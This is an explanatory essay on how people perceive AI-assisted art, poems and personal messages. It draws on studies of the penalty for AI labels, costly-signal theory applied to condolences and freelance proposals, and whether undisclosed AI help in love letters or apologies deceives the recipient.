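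These effects can sound larger than they are. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, half of them randomly labelled as AI-made. The label lowered the average rating by only 0.18 of a point. The effect size was still 0.51, which counts as medium, because people consistently marked down images with that label.

De Rooij (2025) pooled the results of many such studies in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* and found mostly small effects. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the effect was moderate for judgements about a work's meaning and the skill behind it, and small for beauty and emotion. The results also varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people look at art.

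In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested when the bias arises. They used 94 AI-made paintings that people in a pretest could not reliably tell from human ones, and told some viewers that a human had made each painting and others that AI had. The label mattered much less when viewers had to keep a four-digit number in mind, which left little attention for interpreting the painting. It also mattered less when a text of about 30 words helped them make sense of the painting. The text worked by making the paintings more interesting, not more pleasant to look at. An AI label probably puts people off partly because they doubt there is any meaning to find.

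#### Stories and poems

Readers react much as viewers do, although the first results were mixed. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that an AI label lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems but not of short stories. They went on to complete 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which found a penalty for stories too. The penalty averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Ratings fell even for prize-winning stories by human authors when readers believed that AI had written them. Perceived authenticity accounted for the drop in the experiments that measured it.

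Raj and colleagues found that readers marked a story down about as much when told that a person had written it with AI as when told that AI had written it alone. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) instead found the clearest drop in ratings when AI had generated the content. The results may differ because Raj and colleagues told readers that the author had used AI but not what for, so readers could imagine that AI had done most of the work.

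*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI. In its experiment, 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories, both written by the chatbot Claude. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. The difference between the first two is about 4%, close to the average penalty in the larger project, and 254 people are too few to detect an effect of that size. But the stories with no name got the lowest ratings, which a simple dislike of AI would not explain.

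The label had a far greater effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6. Even among readers who knew Claude was the author, those who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more. The averages also don't show that readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story by Claude, while those who liked AI were about as willing to recommend it as one by a human.

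Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The labels shifted people's preferences 13.7 percentage points towards whatever they believed a human had written. AI models given the same task favoured the human label by 34.3 points, perhaps because they had learned this bias from human writing and ratings.

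A label can also affect how viewers feel about the people in a picture. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes two studies in which viewers felt less empathy for suffering people in pictures they believed AI had made. AI had made all the pictures in one study, and human artists had made all of them in the other.

#### Without a label

Most pictures online come with no trustworthy label, so people have to guess whether AI made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test that a popular blog gave its readers in 2024. The 11,123 people who took it saw 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and the median participant identified 60% correctly. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others did so for the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern was equally strong for favourites made by AI.

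Among participants with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a human had made it. Blog readers aren't a cross-section of the public, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on poetry, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem for quality, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think the author was human. People may enjoy a work more because they suspect that a human made it, or they may treat their enjoyment as evidence that a human did.

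Perceived authenticity therefore depends heavily on what people believe about a work's origin, and those beliefs are often wrong. Still, caring about origin is not mere prejudice. Someone who reads a poem about grief to learn how another person bore it has good reason to care whether it came from a person who did, and she can't tell from the wording.

People can also object to AI art for reasons that have little to do with authenticity. Psychologists describing their experiments in Scientific American report that learning how AI art is made affected people's moral judgements of the pictures, but not how appealing they found them. People who knew how AI had produced the pictures did not find them more acceptable when told they had been exhibited, sold or praised. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may reject AI art because it threatens artists' jobs, or because companies trained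 their models on artists' work without consent. These complaints concern the treatment of other artists, so they would apply even if an AI picture expressed its maker perfectly.

### Which parts writers keep for themselves

Writers who use AI often keep one part of the work for themselves, but which part varies. A literary author interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) felt most ownership "over sentences themselves and how sentences are sculpted", and saw ideas and themes as something a culture shares. A hobbyist fantasy writer let AI suggest prompts and settings to "jump straight into writing". People doing other kinds of writing felt the work was theirs because they had come up with the ideas and organised them, so they most wanted to control the planning. Sarah Roth similarly defended her wedding toast by saying the ideas were hers.

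*It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) is based on interviews with 19 professional writers about authenticity, conducted partly just after they had written something with AI. For the literary author, the kind of contribution AI makes matters more than its proportion, which is how the remark in the title measures authenticity. She might not mind if AI supplied 20% of a story as background research, but she would probably mind a great deal if it supplied the last paragraph.

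Experience may matter too. Carson and colleagues cite music research in which experts who composed with AI felt a greater loss of ownership and control than novices did. A beginner who can't yet write a melody gives up less by accepting one from AI.

These interviews suggest that novelists who care about sentences see asking AI for a plot as assistance, while those who care about plots see it as delegation. But the interviews involved few people, all of them willing to discuss AI with researchers.

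### The argument from authenticity

People who think it is wrong to create with AI often seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. Creative work should express its maker.
2. AI comes between the maker and the work, so the work does not express her.
3. Therefore, using AI for creative work is wrong.

The first premise is plausible only for work whose point is self-expression, such as a memoir or a love song. Its supporters include the film director Guillermo del Toro, who said in 2025, when asked about AI, that an artist's duty is to share experience. But a designer commissioned to draw a dentist's logo has to express what the dentist wants to convey, not her own feelings. Much creative work is like this, including film scores and greeting cards.

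The second premise is older than AI. John Ruskin complained in 1853 that industrial manufacturing reduced the maker to a tool, and Walter Benjamin argued in 1935 that mechanical reproduction destroys an artwork's *aura*, its unique presence. Yet few people now deny that photographers express themselves, although the camera forms the image. They do it by choosing the subject, the moment, the frame and which shots to keep. A musician who builds a track from samples of other people's recordings expresses herself in how she selects and combines them. Rubens had assistants who painted large parts of his canvases, and Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out. So a work can express someone even when a machine or another person made much of it.

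Defenders of the premise can reply that AI makes more creative choices than any of these go-betweens. A camera doesn't suggest a different subject, and Rubens's assistants worked to his designs. An image generator given a one-line request determines the composition, colours and faces. Carson and colleagues argue that AI contributes opinions, additions and changes that don't come from the creator.

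The reply works against someone who types one line and keeps the first result, but not against someone who goes through 80 versions because the light is still wrong. In the theoretical paper *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) describes skilled prompting as a kind of negotiation in which people refine what they mean in response to what the model produces. Dolese still expects audiences to see such a person as a curator, because they can't trace the picture back to anything the person visibly did. If Dolese is right, an artist may feel that a work is entirely hers while her audience sees little of her in it. The second premise is therefore true of only some uses of AI, depending on who made the choices that matter in that kind of work.

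Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. "Should" can state a standard for success, as in "a joke should be funny", or a duty. Someone who tells an unfunny joke has failed but hasn't wronged anyone, and a poem that doesn't express its author may be a failure in the same sense. The argument needs a further premise, that it is wrong to make creative work that doesn't express oneself, and few people would accept that about a photographer's catalogue work or a songwriter's jingle.

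#### A wrong to someone, or a loss to the maker

An inauthentic work can be part of a wrong when someone relies on it being authentic. A collector who pays for a painting by Rubens himself but receives one by an assistant can complain of being misled, and so can a reader who buys a memoir that its supposed author never wrote. Neither would have this complaint if the seller had told the truth, even though the work would be no more expressive.

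Suppose a man writes poems with a chatbot and keeps them in a drawer. He deceives nobody and breaks no promise, but he may still lose something. Carson and colleagues argue that creating things expresses a self that already exists, and also helps people form one and make sense of what has happened to them. If he lets the chatbot decide how a poem about his father ends, he may never find out how he would have ended it. That is a reason for him to write the ending himself, and for a friend to advise it, but it isn't grounds for anyone to blame him.

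Someone who believes in duties to oneself might still call his choice wrong, but she would have to explain why it is worse than giving up poetry for golf, which would deprive him of the same chance of self-expression. The participants' slight guilt doesn't settle whether such a choice is wrong. They may have felt guilty because they thought they had let themselves down, or because they had shown the work to other people as entirely their own, and the guilt scale doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

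Carson and colleagues also predict that a culture with more AI-made work will become more uniform and derivative. That would be a loss to everyone, but they did not measure it, and a man who keeps his AI-written poems in a drawer would not contribute to it. His use of AI affects someone else once he copies out a poem for his wife on their anniversary. She may care less about how well it expresses him than about whether he sat down and thought about her.

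## Effort and care in personal messages

A wife who receives an anniversary poem from her husband can infer that he spent part of an evening thinking about her. If she later learns that a chatbot wrote it, the poem is as good as before, but she no longer has that evidence. Love letters, apologies, wedding vows and condolences also serve partly as evidence of the sender's time and thought, which helps explain why people judge the use of AI for them so harshly.

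### How people judge the sender

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. In the five studies that made up the preprint of the same title, the researchers varied how socio-relational the task was, whether the person used AI as a tool or let it do everything, and whether the person acknowledged using it.

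Participants often thought worse of people who used AI, and of their work, but they were harshest about personal messages and far less critical of using AI for code or schedules. They saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy than people who wrote their own. The University of Kent's summary of the research adds that participants still formed these impressions when the user was open about the AI, had good reasons for using it or finished the message personally. Collins writes in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that they also did so when the message was well written.

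These defences may have softened the judgements but did not remove them, which suggests that people object to more than deception or laziness. Being open about using AI should have satisfied anyone who objected only to deception, and a good excuse should have satisfied anyone who objected only to laziness. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people see reduced effort as a sign that the user is less authentic and cares less about the task.

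### A message as evidence

The suspicion is older than chatbots. Collins mentions a character in Bernard Shaw's play *Candida* (1898) who jokes about a machine that could write love letters without effort, then questions whether such letters would mean anything. Economists and biologists have a theory of why they might not. A *costly signal* is an act that is believable evidence of a quality or feeling because it takes so much effort or resources that it would not be worth doing for someone who lacked that quality or feeling.

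Suppose a woman's father has died, and two friends are deciding whether to write to her. One cares about her, and the other doesn't but would like to seem considerate. The table shows what each would gain by writing, in arbitrary units.

| | Friend who cares | Friend who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending a message | 10 | 3 |
| Gain if writing costs 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Gain if AI cuts the cost to 0.2 | 9.8 | 2.8 |

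When writing takes 5 units of effort, only the friend who cares will write, so the woman can treat a message as evidence of care. The same is true for any effort between 3 and 10. When AI cuts the effort to 0.2, both friends write. If she thought there was a 50% chance that a friend cared, a message from that friend doesn't change her estimate. Silence becomes stronger evidence that a friend doesn't care, because someone who won't make even 0.2 units of effort must care very little about how she feels or what she thinks.

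Unlike a practical objection, this problem gets worse as AI improves, because a convincing message that takes little effort to produce is no longer evidence that the sender cared. Admitting to using AI doesn't solve the problem, since a friend who says that ChatGPT wrote their condolences is being honest but also confirming that the message took almost no effort.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, add a second kind of evidence. Some acts are hard to perform without certain knowledge, so performing them shows that a person has it. They apply both kinds of evidence to apologies. On the account they use, a good apology identifies who wronged whom, describes the incident in detail, recognises the harm and admits that the behaviour broke a norm. To do this unaided, the offender has to work out what the other person went through. To succeed, an apology needs both accurate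 details, which show that he understands what he did, and effort, which shows that he values the relationship enough not to repeat it.

A chatbot can cover all four points from a two-line description of the quarrel, and the offender may understand no more than he did before. Wojtowicz and DeDeo report experiments by Glikson and Asscher (2023) in which people rated apologies as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling or grammar had neither effect.

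The moral objection to using AI is clearest for apologies. A man who never writes love letters may disappoint his girlfriend without wronging her, but someone who has hurt a friend owes her some thought about what he did. If he lets AI do that thinking, he still owes it to her, even if the apology is good.

### What happened to cover letters

Job applications are a useful test of the theory because employers use them to infer something they can't observe. They also leave millions of public records, far more than private letters do.

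Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They had an AI model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely the worker had engaged with the particular job, and used click records to estimate how long each proposal took. Before chatbots became common, workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals. Bids ranged from $30 to $250, and a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26. Galdin and Silbert could not detect that employers also paid extra for generic merits such as clear English and a professional tone.

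After AI writing tools spread, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15. Scores also varied more, so each extra point was worth nearly two thirds less than before. Among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool in April 2023, using more than five million proposals from two popular job categories. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation on the platform rose by 22%. Employers seem to have shifted from tailoring, which AI had made easy, to evidence that was harder to fake with AI.

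Both studies support the theory, but they also show that the worked example is an extreme case. Tailoring kept some of its value, perhaps because some workers still didn't bother with it. The consequences are less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimate from a simulation that if proposals carried no information, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch, although who got the jobs may still have changed.

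#### Harder ways to show that one cares

People who lose one signal can look for another. In the theoretical model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), able applicants sometimes respond to easy imitation by producing much more impressive applications, and the extra work can exceed the work AI saved. In the condolence example, if each page of an AI-written letter takes 0.2 units of effort, a caring friend would have to send 16 pages, far more than a mourner wants, before an uncaring friend stopped imitating them. Length has already become a poor guide to effort. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, messages that people wrote with AI were longer than those they wrote alone, but their wording scored lower on a measure of honest, personal expression.

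Vaccari's alternative is to rely on evidence that AI can less easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Reading applications more cleverly may not be enough. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) presents a proof that no screening rule can keep getting a worthwhile benefit from what applicants report as they differ more and more in how well they can manipulate it. For friends, the equivalent might be a visit, a phone call or an afternoon spent helping with the funeral.

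An employer who distrusts cover letters can check a worker's record, and old friends can rely on their history together. People without a record, such as newcomers to a job market or a couple who have been on two dates, have the most to lose. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this pattern because proof matters most where people have little other reason to trust each other.

### Does an AI label count against the sender?

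A recipient who learns that AI helped with an apology could conclude that the sender is cold, or only that she can't learn much about him from it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found a way to separate these reactions. They asked people to imagine that a friend, John, had sent them a message after a community event. Some participants saw a note that John had written parts of it with AI. ChatGPT had in fact generated all the messages, so the wording was the same with and without the note.

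In the first study, 119 participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate as John did. The score was the rating for the warm person divided by the sum of the two ratings, so 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. John's apology scored 0.75 without the AI label and 0.50 with it. As in the condolence example, 0.50 is what we would expect for a message that both kinds of friend would send.

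The second study, which was preregistered and had 280 participants, added messages in which John thanked the recipient or bragged. The label lowered John's warmth rating, on a seven-point scale, from 5.59 to 4.76 when he said thank you and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. These effects are large, at about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations, but each group had only about 35 people.

The AI label did not lower John's ratings when he bragged or blamed the recipient. They rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. If people simply disliked AI users, his ratings should have fallen for these messages too. So the label removes evidence that the sender is warm but doesn't suggest that he is cold. Khadpe and colleagues also expected the label to make unpleasant messages seem less cold, but that prediction needs a larger study.

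Participants who saw the label were also charitable about John's motives. Of the 145 explanations they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the recipient. They still rated his thanks and apologies as less warm. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people expect warm words to come easily to a warm person. This seems to conflict with the idea that effort shows care, because a man who struggles for an hour over a thank-you note would then seem less warm than one who writes it in a minute.

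### What effort is worth besides evidence

People may value the thought behind a personal message as well as the evidence it gives of the sender's feelings. A couple happily married for thirty years might still mind AI-written anniversary letters, though neither has much left to prove. Collins describes a Reddit post by a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. She already had good evidence that he loved her, since he was marrying her, so she may have missed the thought itself. Couples have long married with vows from a prayer book, but those who agree to write their own are asking each other for some individual attention.

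Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, start from the idea that maintaining a relationship takes sincere effort from both partners, so a partner who gets outside help may be doing less than the other expects. They apply this to help from other people online as well as from AI. Whether the helper is a person or an AI may matter less than it seems. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, cite research that found people's satisfaction with a relationship did not differ significantly whether the advice came from AI or from humans.

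#### Admiration for hard work

People also admire effort that achieves nothing. Across eight studies with 5,502 participants, Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *The Moralization of Effort*, found that people considered those who worked harder morally better and were willing to pay them more. The studies covered employment, fitness and charity fundraising. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* replicated the effect in Germany and Mexico, where extra effort made people seem more moral even if it did not improve the result. Older and younger participants reacted alike, according to the peer reviews in Fillon (2025), *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*

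This general admiration probably adds to the dislike of AI-written messages, but it can't be the main cause. It would apply equally to a programmer who lets AI write her code, but Claessens and colleagues found that saving effort did not consistently damage people's reputations across all tasks. People seem to want more effort from a husband writing his vows than from a programmer.

#### Attention to a particular person

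Effort and attention also don't always go together. A man who spends ten hours carving a stock verse into a piece of oak has worked hard without necessarily thinking about the woman he gives it to. A neighbour who writes to a bereaved family, "Your father taught me to drive and never once raised his voice", may need only thirty seconds, but she had to remember him. Her note took far less work than the carving, but it is better evidence that the giver thought about the recipient.

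In *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein (2024) think that effort can produce care as well as reveal it. Their example is a husband who comes to love his wife more deeply by looking after her through a long illness. Similarly, they say, a person who struggles for the right words of condolence is trying to understand what someone else is enduring, and that attempt is itself a way of caring. If a chatbot supplies the words at once, the sender may never make the attempt. This is a reason to write the message oneself even if the recipient would never find out that a chatbot had written it.

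But struggling to write a message doesn't always deepen the writer's understanding of the other person. Someone writing to a grieving friend may be stuck because he is afraid of a clumsy phrase. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *PeerPen* that many members of online mental health communities want to answer a distressed stranger but stay silent because they can't find the words. The researchers built a tool that could draft a reply or suggest changes to the user's own, and interviewed 15 people who tried it on real posts. The tool made replying less of a burden and gave participants more confidence, but they wanted to decide for themselves what to say and what to send.

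Help of this kind can improve the message the recipient gets. *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which AI offered suggestions to people as they wrote to others who needed emotional support. Their replies became more empathetic than those of a control group, especially among people who had found empathy difficult. Hartford and Stein doubt that anyone learns compassion this way, any more than people learn spelling from spell-checkers. Wan and Hwang's interviewees, however, said that asking AI how to handle difficult conversations had made them more empathetic. That is their own assessment, and more empathetic replies during a trial don't show that the skill lasts without the tool.

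Kim and colleagues' participants also worried that once such tools were common, people would doubt replies written without AI. Cui and colleagues found something similar on Freelancer.com, where tailoring became less closely linked to employers' replies even for proposals written without the platform's tool. Those workers may have used another chatbot, but employers could not tell either way. A person who writes every word of a condolence letter may therefore get less credit for it because other people use AI.

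Eulogies fit this pattern less easily, because the person they honour can't receive them. Their audience is the other mourners, who want to hear from someone who knew the person who died. An obituary can be more like a record. *When ChatGPT writes your obituary*, a 2026 episode from Marketplace, features Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80 and lost her brother when she asked ChatGPT for a starting point for her own obituary. She knows her life better than anyone, and nobody will read the text as proof that she cared about someone else, as they might if a relative had used a chatbot to write a tribute to her.

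### Four hard cases

Suppose writing a condolence letter takes a dyslexic man 12 units of effort, instead of the 5 it would take him without dyslexia. Sending it is worth 10 to him, so he doesn't write, and the bereaved woman may mistake his silence for indifference. If AI helps with spelling and sentence structure until the effort falls to 5, he will write, while a dyslexic acquaintance who gains only 3 from sending a letter still won't. Letters are then a better guide to who cares, because AI has removed effort that had nothing to do with caring. If AI writes the whole letter and reduces the effort to 0.2, both men will send one, and the woman again can't tell from the letters who cares more.

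Recipients may be less discerning. Glikson and Asscher's finding about spelling and grammar is reassuring, but Khadpe and colleagues' participants judged John less favourably even when they assumed that he needed help with words. The label in that study didn't reveal what the AI had done or why. A friend who knows about the man's dyslexia and recognises his memories in the letter has much more information to judge by. Better spelling can also make it easier to see what a writer has to offer. Cui and colleagues cite research in which simpler writing aids improved job seekers' chances without making employers less satisfied.

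A man writes to his girlfriend in Portuguese, and AI translates the letter into Korean because they share no language. AI chose every word she reads, but he decided what to tell her and spent as long on it as he would have for a Portuguese reader. If what matters in a love letter is what he wants her to know, this is assistance, whereas typing "something romantic, in Korean" would have been delegation. The translation can still make him sound more formal or more passionate than he is, so he might send the original with it. Learning some Korean would be a stronger sign of care because it would take him longer.

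Another man spends three hours working with a chatbot on a letter to his wife, telling it how they met and rejecting its clichés. Judged by effort, this is as good a signal of care as writing by hand, but only if she knows about it. Many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees saw using AI to think through a relationship as a sign of care. All 26 had used AI that way, most were Chinese, and they mainly had in mind advice about what to say, so they may be more forgiving than a British or American wife who receives a chatbot's letter.

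The extra work may still show in the result. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing AI drafts received more job offers, even though employers couldn't see how long they had spent. But how the husband spent his three hours also matters, because trying to decide which memory would mean most to his wife involves paying more attention to her than trying to make the lines rhyme.

A third man, Tom, remembers his anniversary at a petrol station and writes "Happy anniversary, love Tom" on a card. This takes about as little effort as writing a prompt, and it shows about as much thought. Anyone who objects to AI messages because they take no effort should object to Tom's card too, and his wife may well object to it. But she can see how little trouble he took. If he signed three tender paragraphs from a chatbot without comment, she would probably believe that he had spent an evening writing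 them. That difference may be part of why people in experiments described in PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* felt guilty when they imagined sending such messages.

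## Deception and unacknowledged help

To *deceive* someone is to cause her to believe something one knows is false. Tom deceives his wife if he signs tender paragraphs written by a chatbot and lets her think he wrote them. He can do this without lying, because he never says the words are his.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying and describes a dispute about whether keeping someone from a true belief counts as deception. The dispute doesn't affect Tom's case, because his signature gives his wife a false belief. It could matter for a manager who uses AI to write an email saying that a meeting has moved to Tuesday. Her assistant probably has no opinion about who chose the words, so her silence at most keeps him from a true belief that he has no use for.

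### What the recipient gets wrong

Tom's wife may be wrong about who chose the words, how long he spent on them or what he feels, and she can be right about one and wrong about another. If Tom adores her, the paragraphs mislead her about how he spent his evening but not about his feelings. If he is having an affair, a love letter he wrote unaided over three evenings could deceive her far more seriously.

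AI can also mislead readers in ways the sender didn't intend. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues and then edit AI versions until they reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points), more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (3.7). They also made the writers seem better educated and more likely to be native English speakers.

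The writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. The AI still distorted readers' impressions when it only improved a paragraph the writer had completed, so getting help from AI can mislead readers, as can delegating the writing to it.

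Most of these writers didn't know what impression they were giving, so they weren't deceiving anyone. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about such effects, for example that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. A writer who has read the warning and sends the text anyway is closer to deceiving her readers, though she still can't tell how much her own paragraph misleads them. The study didn't cover personal messages, but a love letter that makes a hesitant man sound certain could mislead his girlfriend about how sure he is, which matters more than who chose the words.

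### Greeting cards and secret friends

Consumer researchers Danielle Hass, Julian Givi and Colleen Kirk tested whether dishonesty explains the guilt people feel about AI-written messages. In five experiments, hundreds of participants imagined using AI to write heartfelt messages such as appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, they felt guiltier about using AI than about writing the message themselves. In their own account, which PsyPost republished, the researchers attribute this guilt to a *source-credit discrepancy*, a gap between who wrote a message and who appears to have written it.

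The guilt might instead come from making too little effort, or from a dislike of AI. To test the first explanation, the researchers asked about greeting cards with preprinted messages. The recipient of such a card knows the sender didn't write the message, and participants felt no guilt. To test the second, the researchers had people imagine that a friend had secretly written the message for them. This produced as much guilt as using AI did.

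The case of the secret friend is good evidence that the guilt isn't mainly about technology. The greeting card is less decisive, because it differs from an AI message in more than honesty. Buying a card takes some thought, since the buyer has to go to a shop, choose a card and pay for it. People also expect less of a card than of a letter. A more direct test would be to have people imagine sending a love letter written by AI and telling the recipient that AI wrote it. If the guilt comes entirely from dishonesty, this admission should remove it.

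Guilt was lower when the sender never delivered the message and when the recipient was an acquaintance. Hass (2026), in *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI*, concludes from the experiments that people feel guilty because they see such messages as dishonest. An undelivered message deceives nobody, so her explanation predicts less guilt. But guilt about neglect would follow the same pattern, because an undelivered message also gives nobody less attention than they deserve, and people owe less attention to acquaintances than to close friends.

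Hass distinguishes guilt from embarrassment and shame. In an interview for TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, she explains that guilt is about doing something that feels wrong to oneself, not only about how one looks to others. That fits the experiments, in which nobody discovered what the sender had done. It is unclear how strong the guilt would be in real life, because participants only imagined sending the messages and the researchers' account for the public gives no effect sizes. Carson and colleagues' participants, who recalled things they had actually made with AI, felt only slightly guilty on average.

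### Whether everyone knows

A sender might reply that he deceives nobody because everyone knows that people use AI to write. If so, an unlabelled message would resemble the preprinted card. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 647 Americans. Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a close friend's thank-you message, an application for a nanny job, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT generated all four, and the researchers made minor edits.

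Some participants were told nothing about how the email was written. Others were told that Alex had written every word, that AI had generated all of it, or that either was possible. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The table gives the average impression on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for all participants.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex | Difference from "Alex wrote every word" (*d*) |
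|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 | 1.69 |

The effect of knowing that AI had generated the email is about twice Cohen's benchmark for a large effect. But participants who didn't know how the email was written rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written it, which suggests that they hadn't considered that AI might have been used.

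Zhu and Molnar also estimated how suspicious people became once someone raised the possibility. They assumed that a participant who is unsure forms an impression partway between the two certain ones, in proportion to how likely she thinks each is. The implied probability that AI wrote the email is then

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20,

or 19.4% with unrounded figures. It ranged from 14% for the cover letter to 24% for the nanny's application. People may have had stronger suspicions that they chose not to act on, because wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being naive.

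Zhu and Molnar consider these impressions too favourable, because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the 46% includes people who had used AI once, perhaps to tidy up a paragraph, whereas the experiment was about emails that AI had generated entirely. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%. A 19% chance that AI wrote a given email may therefore be about right or even too high. Only the participants who heard nothing about AI and showed no suspicion at all plainly misjudged the situation.

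People were aware that others use AI to write messages. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had at some time used it to write or edit messages, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. They didn't apply this knowledge to the email in front of them. The sender's defence that "everyone knows" requires readers to know that he used AI for this particular message, not just that people use it in general.

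The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 Americans and new messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants who were told nothing about the source assumed as much mental effort as those who knew a person had written the message. So people who don't know that AI wrote a message also overestimate the sender's effort, which they care about in personal messages. Frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else, but they penalised AI use slightly less when they knew about it, according to Molnar's summary for The Conversation.

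Both experiments used imagined messages. Zhu and Molnar ran the first in November 2024, and people may have become warier since, as Molnar notes teachers already have. Close friends may also notice signs that strangers miss. In *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular people, odd wording helped close friends detect the imitation. But those friends were looking for a fake, which a woman reading an anniversary letter doesn't usually do.

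A man who sincerely believes that his girlfriend expects him to use AI isn't deceiving her, even if he is mistaken about what she knows. In the experiments, he could easily avoid this mistake by asking her.

### Ghostwriting that deceives nobody

The case against hidden AI use is that the sender knowingly leaves the recipient with a false belief about something that matters to her, without the kind of excuse that planning a surprise party would give him. This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. If it is sound, it should also apply to human ghostwriting, but only when the ghostwriting misleads people.

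#### Presidents and their speechwriters

Presidents have long read out other people's words, and their speechwriters discuss it openly. In *In review President Obama's top speeches as chosen by his speechwriters*, one of them says a line in a health care speech came from Ted Kennedy, not from him or Barack Obama. The convention extends even to mourning. In the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, Cody Keenan, Obama's former director of speechwriting, talks about speeches after the shootings in Tucson and Newtown and about the eulogy for Clementa Pinckney, a pastor killed in Charleston. Listeners who know the convention expect the president to stand behind the words, not to have written them.

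The convention doesn't cover everything a speech can lead people to believe. Peggy Noonan wrote a passage about Ronald Reagan's feelings for his 1989 farewell address without knowing whether it was true, according to Tufts' *Six Overlooked Speeches*. Even listeners who know about speechwriters assume that a president who describes his feelings has them. Reagan could read the draft and strike out anything false, and if he did feel that way, Noonan's guess misled nobody. Likewise, a man can let a chatbot write "I have never been happier" for him without misleading anyone if it is true, but only he can check that.

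#### Memoirs and form letters

Whether a ghostwritten memoir deceives depends more on the reader. Someone who buys a retired footballer's life story may assume that a professional wrote it, and mostly wants to know what happened in the dressing room. A reader who has never heard of ghostwriters may feel cheated, and a publisher can prevent that by naming the writer on the cover. People buy a novelist's memoir partly for her sentences, so a secret ghostwriter would mislead even readers who expect footballers to use one.

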